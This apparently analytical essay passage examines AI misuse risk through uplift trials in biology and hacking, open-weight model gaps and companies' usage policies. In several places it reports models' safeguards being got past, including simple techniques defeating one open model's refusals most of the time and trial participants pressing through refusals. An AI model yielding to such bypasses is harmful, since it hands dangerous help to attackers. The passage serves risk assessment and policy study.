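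Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of harms and offers no way to measure them. The comparison with a baseline entered AI policy mainly through a dispute about whether developers should publish their models' weights. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant quantity was "marginal risk", meaning how much open models add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of their method:

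1. Specify the threat: who might do what, and how.
2. Work out the existing risk without open models.
3. Work out the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step gives p0 and the fourth gives p1 − p0. The simple formula has no separate terms for the steps on defences, but defences affect every number in it. For example, a bank that blocks suspicious transfers makes a scammer less likely to succeed with or without AI.

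Kapoor and colleagues thought that people had failed to address each other's arguments because their studies had covered different steps. For example, showing that a model will answer dangerous questions does not show what a search engine would have supplied. In early 2024 they judged the evidence of marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and they expected that judgment to change as models and defences changed.

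### What makes a text useful to an attacker

Two answers on the same subject can differ enormously in uplift, most obviously because one gives more actionable detail. But detail isn't enough by itself, since a protocol full of precise quantities can still fail if one step is missing.

How much a missing step matters depends on the reader. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of routine genetic engineering, found that leading models could handle many individual operations but couldn't reliably combine them into a complete, working plan. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a whole protocol, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts each. The failures were mostly near misses, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch. A professional could fix such a plan in minutes, but a beginner would get stuck at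 the mistake, probably without knowing why.

Error correction fills that gap, and a book can't provide it because it can't give feedback on a reader's failed result. People who need a correction have usually completed the earlier steps, so a short troubleshooting answer may go to a more dangerous person than a long introduction does.

Tailoring means fitting an answer to the user's equipment, budget, skills or target. Newspapers already print general advice about fraud, but a model adds something new when it writes a message to fool a particular accounts clerk, naming her manager and a supplier she knows. Translating or summarising a text the user already has tends to add less.

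Little of this applies to a bigoted essay. A model can make the essay longer, tidier and better suited to its audience, but this doesn't help the user do anything beyond publishing it.

### Trials on paper

To estimate p1 and p0, researchers must have some people try a task with a model and others try it without one. Asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical, so the trials use substitute tasks, the easiest of which is writing a plan.

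AI developers have run trials of this kind and published the results in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier trials often had only eight to ten participants. Even so, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire bioweapons when it tested Claude 4, and this contributed to its choice of stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

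Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to a limited group in spring 2026, reports two further trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, gives the virology results. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with a version of Mythos Preview that worked as an agent. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6.

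The scores that rose from 0.27 to 0.68 are for protocols, so the rise is not a 41-point uplift in p1, the chance that an attempt works. If one critical failure is enough to ruin an attempt, a protocol with four may do no better than one with seven. The improvement still matters, because a few more like it could bring the number of critical failures near zero, and the chance of success might then rise suddenly.

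In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, did not cross the company's threshold for helping with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". Most public trials have studied novices, so they provide little evidence about that claim.

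Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, ran a larger trial with 57 participants on computer-based biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. Participants in the control condition could search the web but could not use AI, including Google's automatic summaries. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

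Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio is large partly because the controls got only about 5% right. The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices made the results worse. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

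The trial wasn't blind, since participants could tell whether they had a chatbot, and a few found some test questions posted in full online. These flaws could shift the estimate, though they seem unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A bigger concern is that people who can answer questions about laboratory work may not be able to do the work itself.

### The wet-lab trial

By early 2025 that doubt had become pressing. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a co-author of the trial that followed (METR, 2026). Nobody knew whether this ability would help a beginner in a laboratory.

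*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It paid them to work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The five tasks resembled the steps virologists take to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used a harmless virus and split the work into separate exercises. Participants received only safety training and, at the start, four hours of training in how to use a chatbot. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

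The study randomly assigned 76 people to a control group that could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Uplift, measured as p1 − p0, was −1.4 percentage points.

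This was a surprise, because the researchers had planned for 40.4% success with AI and 18.8% without, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. So few people in either group finished that the trial could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the model cutting success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

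The rest of the data slightly favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing and maintaining cells, against 55.3% of the controls, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks, using a method they chose after seeing how few people had finished, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups nonetheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

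Planning mistakes may partly explain why AI didn't help novices more in the lab. A popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get only by doing it, in which case better models wouldn't change the result much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by going back through the chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that the handwork was the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials at once and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked.

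The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), though the others might have failed anyway. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots gave novices little help, but much weaker evidence about the models people use now.

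### The cyber trials

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned a similar trial on hacking from RAND, a research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people of different skill levels attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026, half with access to AI models and half without. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

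On the easiest attack, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it, while technical participants with AI were only 5 points more likely to finish than those without it. Novices benefited most at the start. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, this supports the worry that a model may increase the number of attempts as well as their success. Safeguards made some difference, since half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages to get an answer.

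RAND published these results on May 28, 2026, and its own researchers surpassed them within a month. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the person in charge did little except deal with frozen programs.

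People in the first trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, but with an agent they could skip both steps. For anyone able to install Claude Code, p1 on the harder challenges rose from nearly zero to nearly one within months. Real networks should be harder to attack, because the challenges had no defenders trying to detect the attack, but basing a usage policy on the first trial would still be rash.

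### What a trial can show about one answer

A trial measures the effect of weeks of access to a model, but a company's moderators and classifiers have to judge single answers. Each participant in Active Site's AI group sent about 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the trial. The average gain was nearly zero, which suggests that most of the answers added little. Participants who used the models more were also no more likely to succeed at growing cells. A single correction could still have made the difference between failure and success for someone. To judge a single answer, a reviewer has to check whether it is detailed, complete and correct, and whether it removes an obstacle that this user couldn't have got past otherwise.

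Trials can also miss the effects that matter most. In the invented example of the weapon, a rise from 1% to 3% added 2,000 expected deaths. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 1,500 participants, ten times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A trial of the usual size would probably find no significant effect, which a careless reader would take to mean there was no risk.

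Success in a laboratory is only one part of an attack. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or want to hurt anyone. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. That is only a judgment, but it is a reason not to put a laboratory ratio straight into the harm formula.

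### When the alternative improves

So far p0 has mostly meant what somebody can do with the internet. But the best alternative to one company's model may be another model, especially an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run privately.

Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months for an older version, GLM-5.2. The British institute put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability may be smaller. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026)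 put it at 93 days on December 3 for the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open models also refuse less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The developer can't fix this later, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

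A closed company's refusal therefore prevents less harm as open models improve. In the earlier example, ten people attempting a mass-casualty weapon have a 1% chance of success with the internet and 3% with the best closed model, so a refusal at first prevents 2,000 expected deaths. If an open model then gives them a 2.5% chance, the same refusal prevents a rise of only half a percentage point, or 500 expected deaths. When open models reach 3%, it prevents none.

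This arithmetic is correct for each company but can lead to a bad result when they all rely on it. Imagine five developers whose models are equally good at helping with a weapon. Each can truthfully argue that its uplift is zero, because a user it refuses will go to one of the other four. If all five help for that reason, attackers get the full rise from 1% to 3%, and no developer counts itself responsible. So a company deciding what to refuse should also ask what would happen if its competitors followed the same rule, especially for biological weapons, where a few large developers may still be able to keep help from attackers if they all refuse.

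The stronger reply to the shrinking gap is that even a temporary delay helps. If the ten attempts are spread evenly over a year, keeping attackers from reaching p1 for the first six months lowers the chance of success for five of them. That prevents 1,000 expected deaths, even if an open model offers the same help from the seventh month on. Defenders can also use the time. AISI describes the gap as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

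When Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated attacks on its own, it released the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone, about five months after the announcement. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones. But the argument for a head start doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that has already been fixed, whatever model they use.

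The benefit depends on people installing the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so defenders can lose their head start if the update reaches users slowly. The cyber figures should not be applied to biology, because AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and a defence such as a new vaccine takes far longer to prepare than a software update.

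Refusing to write the bigoted essay doesn't give anyone that time. People could write such essays long before chatbots existed, and nobody can use a six-month delay to protect the public against them.

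## What the published policies permit and forbid

AI companies' usage rules ban some acts, such as inciting violence or developing a weapon, and some kinds of content, such as hate speech or pornography. Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to translate a Nazi leaflet for a lesson. Her request wouldn't violate a ban on inciting hatred, because she isn't inciting anyone, but it would violate a ban on hateful content, at least on a literal reading, because the translation would still be hateful.

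A company that wanted to permit offensive expression but strictly limit dangerous help would write most of its rules about what users do. It would reserve content rules for outputs that do harm whatever the user intends, such as a sexual image of a child, or that give the user a dangerous ability, such as a nerve-agent protocol. The big American developers have partly adopted this approach for hateful opinion, but they are much less consistent about sexual content and falsehood.

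### Four policies side by side

Anthropic's current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in such documents. OpenAI's took effect eight days later. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on December 17, 2024. The rules for the chatbot Grok used to appear under the name xAI, but the current version, in effect since August 14, 2026, comes from SpaceXSI (2026).

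| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful opinion | Act: promoting "hateful behavior" or discrimination | Act: "hate-based violence" | Content: "hatred or hate speech" | No rule |
| Weapons | Act: designing, making, testing or illegally acquiring weapons of any kind | Act: developing, procuring or using weapons of any kind | Content: instructions for illegal substances or goods; weapons not named | Act: developing weapons of mass destruction |
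| Harassment | Act: bullying, humiliating or harassing people | Act: threats, intimidation, harassment, defamation | Act: harassment, bullying, "the insulting of others" | Act: stalking, doxing, defamation |
| Intimate images | Act: making, sharing or threatening to share them without consent | Content: any "non-consensual intimate content" | Content: anything that facilitates them | Act: undressing real people or depicting them pornographically |
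| Political persuasion | Act: deceiving voters or officials | Act: campaigning at scale, honest or not | Act: misleading claims about democratic processes | No specific rule |
| Main exceptions | Disclosed parody and fiction; authorised security work; some government contracts | Approved partners, case by case | Education, documentary, science, art, or large public benefit | Official testers, or written consent |

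The policies differ on an essay arguing that people of a certain religion make bad citizens. SpaceXSI has no rule against it, and OpenAI forbids it only if it calls for violence. Google probably forbids it as "hate speech", though it never defines the term. Anthropic forbids it if it promotes a discriminatory practice, such as barring believers from public office. If the essay only sneers at believers, its author could argue that Anthropic's policy doesn't apply because a sneer isn't "hateful behavior".

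SpaceXSI's lenient 2026 policy, like the 2025 version, has no rule on hate speech, but it forbids users to generate anything illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction". Users in a country with strict hate-speech laws therefore have to obey those laws, though the policy lists none of them. The company has also become stricter about how users depict real people. xAI (2025) told users they were free to use the service "as you see fit", subject to a short list of conditions. The 2026 version drops that phrase and adds bans on "undressing or nudifying" real people and on portraying anyone in a "false light", an American legal term for a misleading and offensive portrayal.

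Google's policy explicitly bans insulting people but never mentions weapons. Its bans on facilitating terrorism and on instructions for making illegal substances cover much of what the other companies list as weapons, though readers have to infer this. The omission therefore doesn't show that Google worries more about insults than about nerve gas.

Weapons rules that prohibit acts such as developing, acquiring or testing leave a gap. A student who asks for a nerve-agent protocol out of curiosity is doing none of these, so he may not be breaking Anthropic's rule or OpenAI's, yet neither company would want its model to answer him. Training and real-time classifiers have to close this gap, and they do so based on what the answer contains. This fits Scanlon's view of recipes and explains why Anthropic doesn't count every blocked answer as a violation by the user.

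OpenAI and Anthropic restrict different kinds of political persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to have the model draft a speech for a person to deliver, but not a mass email to voters, even if the email is entirely true. Anthropic has no general ban on such emails, but it forbids campaigners to lie to voters, impersonate a candidate or disguise automated messages as human ones.

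The policies differ most on sexual content. Suppose a user wants an explicit story about two fictional adults. Anthropic forbids it, along with all other "erotic chats". Google forbids content made for "sexual gratification", but may make an exception for art. OpenAI's usage policy bans sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything sexual involving minors, so it seems to allow the story. SpaceXSI's rules on sexual content cover only real people and children. The story wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so these differences have nothing to do with uplift.

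Google's exceptions mostly protect expression. *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which introduced them, said they would cover certain educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. The history teacher with her Nazi leaflet would be an obvious candidate, but the policy only says that Google "may" make exceptions, so she can't know in advance whether she has one. She shouldn't need one under Anthropic's rule on hate, because translating a leaflet for a lesson doesn't promote hate.

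OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their exceptions for organisations whose work looks dangerous. OpenAI may exempt a partner after reviewing the proposed use and the safeguards, and its main example is national security. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers". Its hacking rules allow people to test a system only with the owner's permission. Such exceptions are sensible for dual-use help, where so much depends on who is asking, but they would be odd for opinions because a company would have to decide which customers it could trust with them.

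### What Anthropic changed and what it kept

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) collected eight companies' policies in May and June 2025 for a larger successor to the Future of Free Speech report on chatbot policies. They quoted Anthropic's rule on violence and hate in full, so readers can compare the old wording with the new. Anthropic changed the rule sometime after they collected it and before November 2026.

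In 2025 Anthropic forbade users to "depict support for" organisations or individuals associated with extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour. Read literally, the rule banned an ordinary thriller scene in which a character cheers for a terrorist group. Users now may not "provide material support for" such groups, a phrase American criminal law uses for giving terrorists money, training and other practical help. Because the new rule covers conduct rather than content, a novelist doesn't break it by writing such a scene.

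The change is good for fiction but may cause trouble elsewhere. American courts apply the material-support laws to terrorism, whereas Anthropic applies its phrase to anyone "associated with" hateful behaviour, which it doesn't define. A volunteer might use Claude to keep the accounts of a church that preaches against homosexuality. Bookkeeping is material support in the ordinary sense, and the policy's wording leaves open whether the church is associated with hateful behaviour, though Anthropic probably has no interest in its accounts. Anthropic still forbids propaganda for terrorists, because users may not "promote" terrorism.

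Anthropic also dropped the phrase "any other identifying trait" from its rule on discrimination. Taken literally, that phrase protected smokers and supporters of a football club. The new version adds caste and disability to the listed traits. The list still leaves some room for others, because it follows the word "including", which lawyers usually read as introducing examples, but it is now much easier to guess what else might belong on it.

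The old rule covered only people who promote discriminatory practices, and the new one also covers people who engage in them. A landlord who asks Claude to discard every rental application with a foreign-sounding surname is discriminating, even though he isn't promoting discrimination. This change brings the rule closer to what most countries' laws already forbid.

Anthropic's wording on falsehood has moved the other way. The 2025 policy forbade users to "create and disseminate" misleading information about a person or group. The 2026 policy forbids them to "create or disseminate" it, so a user can now break the rule by generating a false paragraph without sharing it. The change may only have been meant to tidy the drafting. Read literally, though, it forbids a teacher to generate a fake news story for an exercise in spotting fake news. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire,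 or fiction", but this exemption is attached to the clause on impersonation, so it is unclear whether the teacher could rely on it.

Anthropic bans false or misleading information about medicine, health or science whether or not the user intends to mislead, so someone who asks for the best case for a discredited theory may be breaking the rule. Google's approach is better because most of its clauses on misinformation end with "in order to deceive", which limits them to lying. That wording doesn't cover the teacher or the person asking about a discredited theory, but it does cover a seller of fake cancer cures.

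Two other parts of Anthropic's policy are about content alone. One bans sexually explicit material, which covers any depiction of sex acts. The other forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence and gore. Applied strictly, this second rule would rule out slapstick that trivialises violence and the many epic poems that glorify it, such as the *Iliad*, but presumably nobody applies it that way.

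Anthropic presents its policy as a way to prevent "real-world harm", but it doesn't explain what harm an explicit story about invented adults would do. Anthropic may not want to sell erotica, or it may worry that a model that writes it is easier to push towards sexual content about real people or children. A company is entitled to decide what it sells, but it would be more accurate to call that a product decision than a measure against harm.

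The universal part of Anthropic's policy has 15 unranked headings, so a reader can't tell from the text whether gore matters as much as bioweapons. Anthropic's behaviour specification for its models, set out in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), reserves firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. For everything else, it explains the company's reasons so that the model can use judgment. This approach suits the distinction between opinions and dangerous help. A firm rule blocks few legitimate requests where almost no one has a good reason to ask, but requests for offensive text come from novelists, teachers and comedians as well as bigots. The usage policy and the constitution can still conflict over a particular request. Claude might reasonably judge that a violent comic sketch is harmless and write it, though the user has arguably broken the policy by asking.

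### OpenAI's fixed rules and its defaults

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, with root rules at the top and guidelines at the bottom. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list three levels between them: system, developer and user. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Until September 2025, OpenAI called the top level "platform" and gave it the same authority as system instructions. It then renamed the level "root" and moved it above system instructions.

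OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses two examples to illustrate its ranking of rules and user requests, which closely matches the distinction between offensive speech and dangerous help. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because the rule against it outranks any user request. It should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, because that request outranks the rule against abuse.

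Some defaults are harder to override than guidelines. For example, a user who wants the model to give up its objectivity has to ask explicitly. The model shouldn't argue only one side because a user seems to enjoy it. If the user is preparing for a debate and asks for one side of the case, the model should write it.

OpenAI describes its hard rules as mostly aimed at behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the ranking itself. That list doesn't include offence. Yet the February 2025 version treated hateful content much more strictly than this suggests. Mowshowitz's summary of that version puts the rules against hateful content and abuse among the platform rules, which users couldn't override. OpenAI's March 2026 article, however, calls the rule against abuse a lower-authority policy. The two accounts may describe different versions,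 or Mowshowitz's list may follow the document's headings more closely than its levels of authority.

By March 2026, a user could waive the rule against abuse. A decent argument for treating abuse and hate differently is that a man who asks the model to mock his haircut has consented to the mockery, but he can't consent for everyone of another religion. The argument is weaker when only he will read the result, since the father and children in Waldron's example never see it. But the model usually can't tell whether he will keep the text private or post it.

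The February 2025 version also sorted some content into three classes, which Mowshowitz lists:

- Prohibited content consisted only of sexual content involving minors.
- Restricted content included information hazards and sensitive personal data.
- Sensitive content included erotica and gore, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts.

OpenAI allowed the model to transform restricted and sensitive content that the user supplied, such as by translating or summarizing it, but not prohibited content. For an information hazard, the likely reasoning is that a user who pastes in a text already has it, so the model adds little. That reasoning doesn't apply to sexual material about children, which is harmful even if it gives no one a new ability.

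The reasoning can also fail for hazardous information. If a would-be attacker has a protocol in a language he can't read, a translation may be the most useful thing a model could give him. A summary of a 300-page manual might pick out the two pages that matter, which is what Bostrom called an attention hazard. So permission to transform restricted content should depend on whether the user could already use the text, but the summary of the rule doesn't include that condition.

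Hateful opinion fell outside the three classes and had its own rule. This made it unclear how to treat a bigoted essay, since the rule prohibited hateful content but OpenAI also stated that no idea is inherently off limits. One way to reconcile the two is to let the model explain and even argue for an ugly idea, but not write abuse aimed at the people concerned. In practice, an argument against a group often differs from abuse of it mainly in tone.

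In December 2025 OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. The ordinary rules allow adults much of this. A stricter standard for teenagers is consistent with Scanlon's argument, which was only about adults.

OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target, and usually writes it to be zero to three months ahead of how its models actually behave.

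Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* mixes the two concerns more. Its aim is to avoid outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offence", as though the two differed only in degree. It also says Gemini should not "encourage or enable" dangerous activities, a phrase that covers both persuading people and equipping them, which Scanlon tried to separate. Combining them is defensible for suicide, the guidelines' own example, because encouraging a person in crisis may be as dangerous as giving them instructions. It makes less sense for something like an essay praising bare-knuckle boxing.

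### Meta's internal standards and China's rules

Public policies are usually short. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* applies to people who download that model's weights. It first bans using the model to violate the law or other people's rights, and the first example it gives is violence or terrorism. Readers can't tell from this whether Meta's own chatbot should draw a picture of a fight.

Meta's rules for violent images are in internal standards that became public through the press, and Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes them. If a user asks for a picture of "kids fighting", the chatbot may show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. If a user asks for a man disembowelling a woman, it may show him threatening her with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it. Pictures of adults punching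 or kicking each other are acceptable, even if the victim is elderly, as long as they don't show death or gore. Meta didn't comment on these examples.

These are purely content rules. They limit how much a picture can show, regardless of why the user wants it or what he might do with it. Uplift plays no part, because a drawing of a chainsaw doesn't make anyone more capable of violence. Meta's staff were deciding how much unpleasantness the chatbot should produce, and their decisions look arbitrary because they rest mostly on taste.

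The standards are at least clear. Two employees judging a new image could compare it with the examples and reach the same answer, which would be much harder if they had to apply a public ban on "violence". The press coverage also shows why companies keep such documents private. A written statement that a picture of a boy punching a girl is acceptable reads like approval and leads to bad headlines.

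Chinese developers have less freedom to decide where to draw the line, because they answer to regulators whose list of forbidden risks includes subverting state power. DeepSeek's policy, as quoted by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, prohibits content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar". All three words describe how people react to a text rather than what it enables them to do.

A Chinese company can't be permissive about political opinion and strict only about dangerous help, because its government considers some opinions dangerous. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked Alibaba and DeepSeek last of eight companies for "free-speech culture", and blamed China's strict control of AI-generated content. In their tests, only these two companies' models refused to set out the arguments for a position, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as Taiwan or the Tiananmen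 massacre.

Other countries face the same risk. If a government or company puts an opinion in the same category as a weapon, it can use the case for strictness about weapons to justify suppressing the opinion. A policy that defines dangerous help by operational uplift is harder to abuse in this way, because an essay on Taiwanese independence doesn't make anyone better at building a bomb.

### How clear the rules are

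Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues graded the 2025 policies against Article 19, as the 2024 report had done. They chose it over the First Amendment because the First Amendment also protects speech that many other democracies ban. The Rabat Plan of Action distinguishes three categories of hateful speech: speech that is a crime, speech that may justify a civil lawsuit or an administrative penalty, and speech that is legal but raises concerns about tolerance and civility. The researchers were interested in the third category, which includes most bigoted essays.

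Lawyers call Article 19's requirement of clarity the legality test. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied it to rules on hate using four questions from a UN expert on free expression. They asked which groups the rule protects, what harm it is meant to prevent, what kinds of hate speech it covers, and whether it exempts anyone, such as journalists. In rules on disinformation, they looked for a definition and a specific harm.

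No company with a rule on either subject passed. None adequately explained what harm its hate-speech rule was meant to prevent, and none had an adequate exemption. The table shows where some companies did better and the total points each received for its terms and policies.

| Company | Specifies protected groups | Gives some detail on types of hate | Defines disinformation | Points out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
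| xAI | No rule | No rule | No rule | 11 |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 4 |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | 4 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | 2 |

Mistral, a French company, was the only one that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues credited with a complete list of protected characteristics: race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status and caste. That mark was generous, because Mistral's terms of service contain a different list that ends in "etc." Several other marks were generous too. The researchers accepted definitions of disinformation that they called broad and general, and said they would expect more in future.

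None of the companies clearly stated the legitimate aim that Article 19 also requires. To meet the necessity requirement, a company should consider ways to protect people without restricting speech, choose the tool that intrudes on speech least, and check that it works. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got full marks on all three steps, although none of their policies went through them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave them credit for system cards and public statements about reducing refusals.

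That evidence doesn't show much about whether a ban on hate speech is necessary. Meta, for instance, reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This is welcome, but a developer can make a model refuse less without asking whether the written ban is needed. A company that had asked might have concluded that a ban on threats and harassment would protect people just as well.

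The totals also need careful reading. xAI came first by a wide margin, presumably in large part because it had no rules on hate speech or disinformation that could lose it points. That is fair if the aim is to measure freedom, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well a policy is written. The scoring left out weapons, so it can't show whether a company was lenient about opinions but strict about dangerous help. Some of the policies have also changed since then. OpenAI's usage policy no longer mentions "disinformation" or "misinformation", so it can't now be judged on whether it defines them.

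The best defence of vague wording is that no set of rules can foresee every case. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs interpretation and explicit rulings before anyone can apply it to messy cases, so it adds worked examples near the difficult boundaries. The comparison is good, but the usage policies don't meet the standard it sets. Courts publish their rulings, so people can learn what a vague clause has come to mean, but a Google user who wants to know what counts as "hate speech" has no comparable body of decisions to consult.

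OpenAI's page on political campaigning is a partial exception because it gives examples of permitted and forbidden uses, but it still leaves some cases unclear. The company defines campaigning as messaging at scale, yet its forbidden examples include creating "posts" and "comments", with no number specified. A supporter who wants help with one Facebook post about a candidate could reasonably read the page as permitting or forbidding it.

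Another defence is that precise rules are easier to get around. This argument is strong for rules about weapons, because an attacker could learn which steps in a synthesis matter from a public list of exactly which ones the model won't discuss. It is much weaker for rules about hateful opinion, because a bigot who learns where the line is can only use that knowledge to stay within the rules. If a company doesn't like what he can then write, it has drawn the line in the wrong place. So a company could reasonably keep the technical details of its weapons rules secret while publishing its rules on hate speech in full.

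Meta's experience suggests another reason the wording stays vague, and it is probably a major one. A hate-speech rule clear enough to pass the legality test would have to describe some ugly statements that the company permits, and a journalist would certainly quote them. Vague wording protects the company but leaves users to guess what they may write.

Losing an account can be a severe penalty for a business built on one company's model. OpenAI lets people appeal enforcement decisions, and several other companies allow appeals against suspensions. But a user who has lost an account over "hate speech" can't easily show that the company made a mistake when the company hasn't defined the term.

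## Judging the user's intention or judging the answer

A refusal can depend on what the user means to do, on what the answer contains, or on both. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a spherical bomb one metre in radius in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which it replaced a year later. If a user only asks for the bomb's volume, the model should work it out (about 4.2 cubic metres) and may add a short safety note. If the user says he is building the bomb and wants the volume so he can buy enough explosives, the model should refuse.

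The calculation is the same in both cases. The formula for the volume of a sphere is in school textbooks, so the answer gives the bomb-builder no operational uplift, and it is not offensive. OpenAI therefore needed another reason to refuse, and wrote that helping a user who has revealed an illicit purpose "would be an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior", even if the model would have given the same information in another context.

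### Complicity as a reason to refuse

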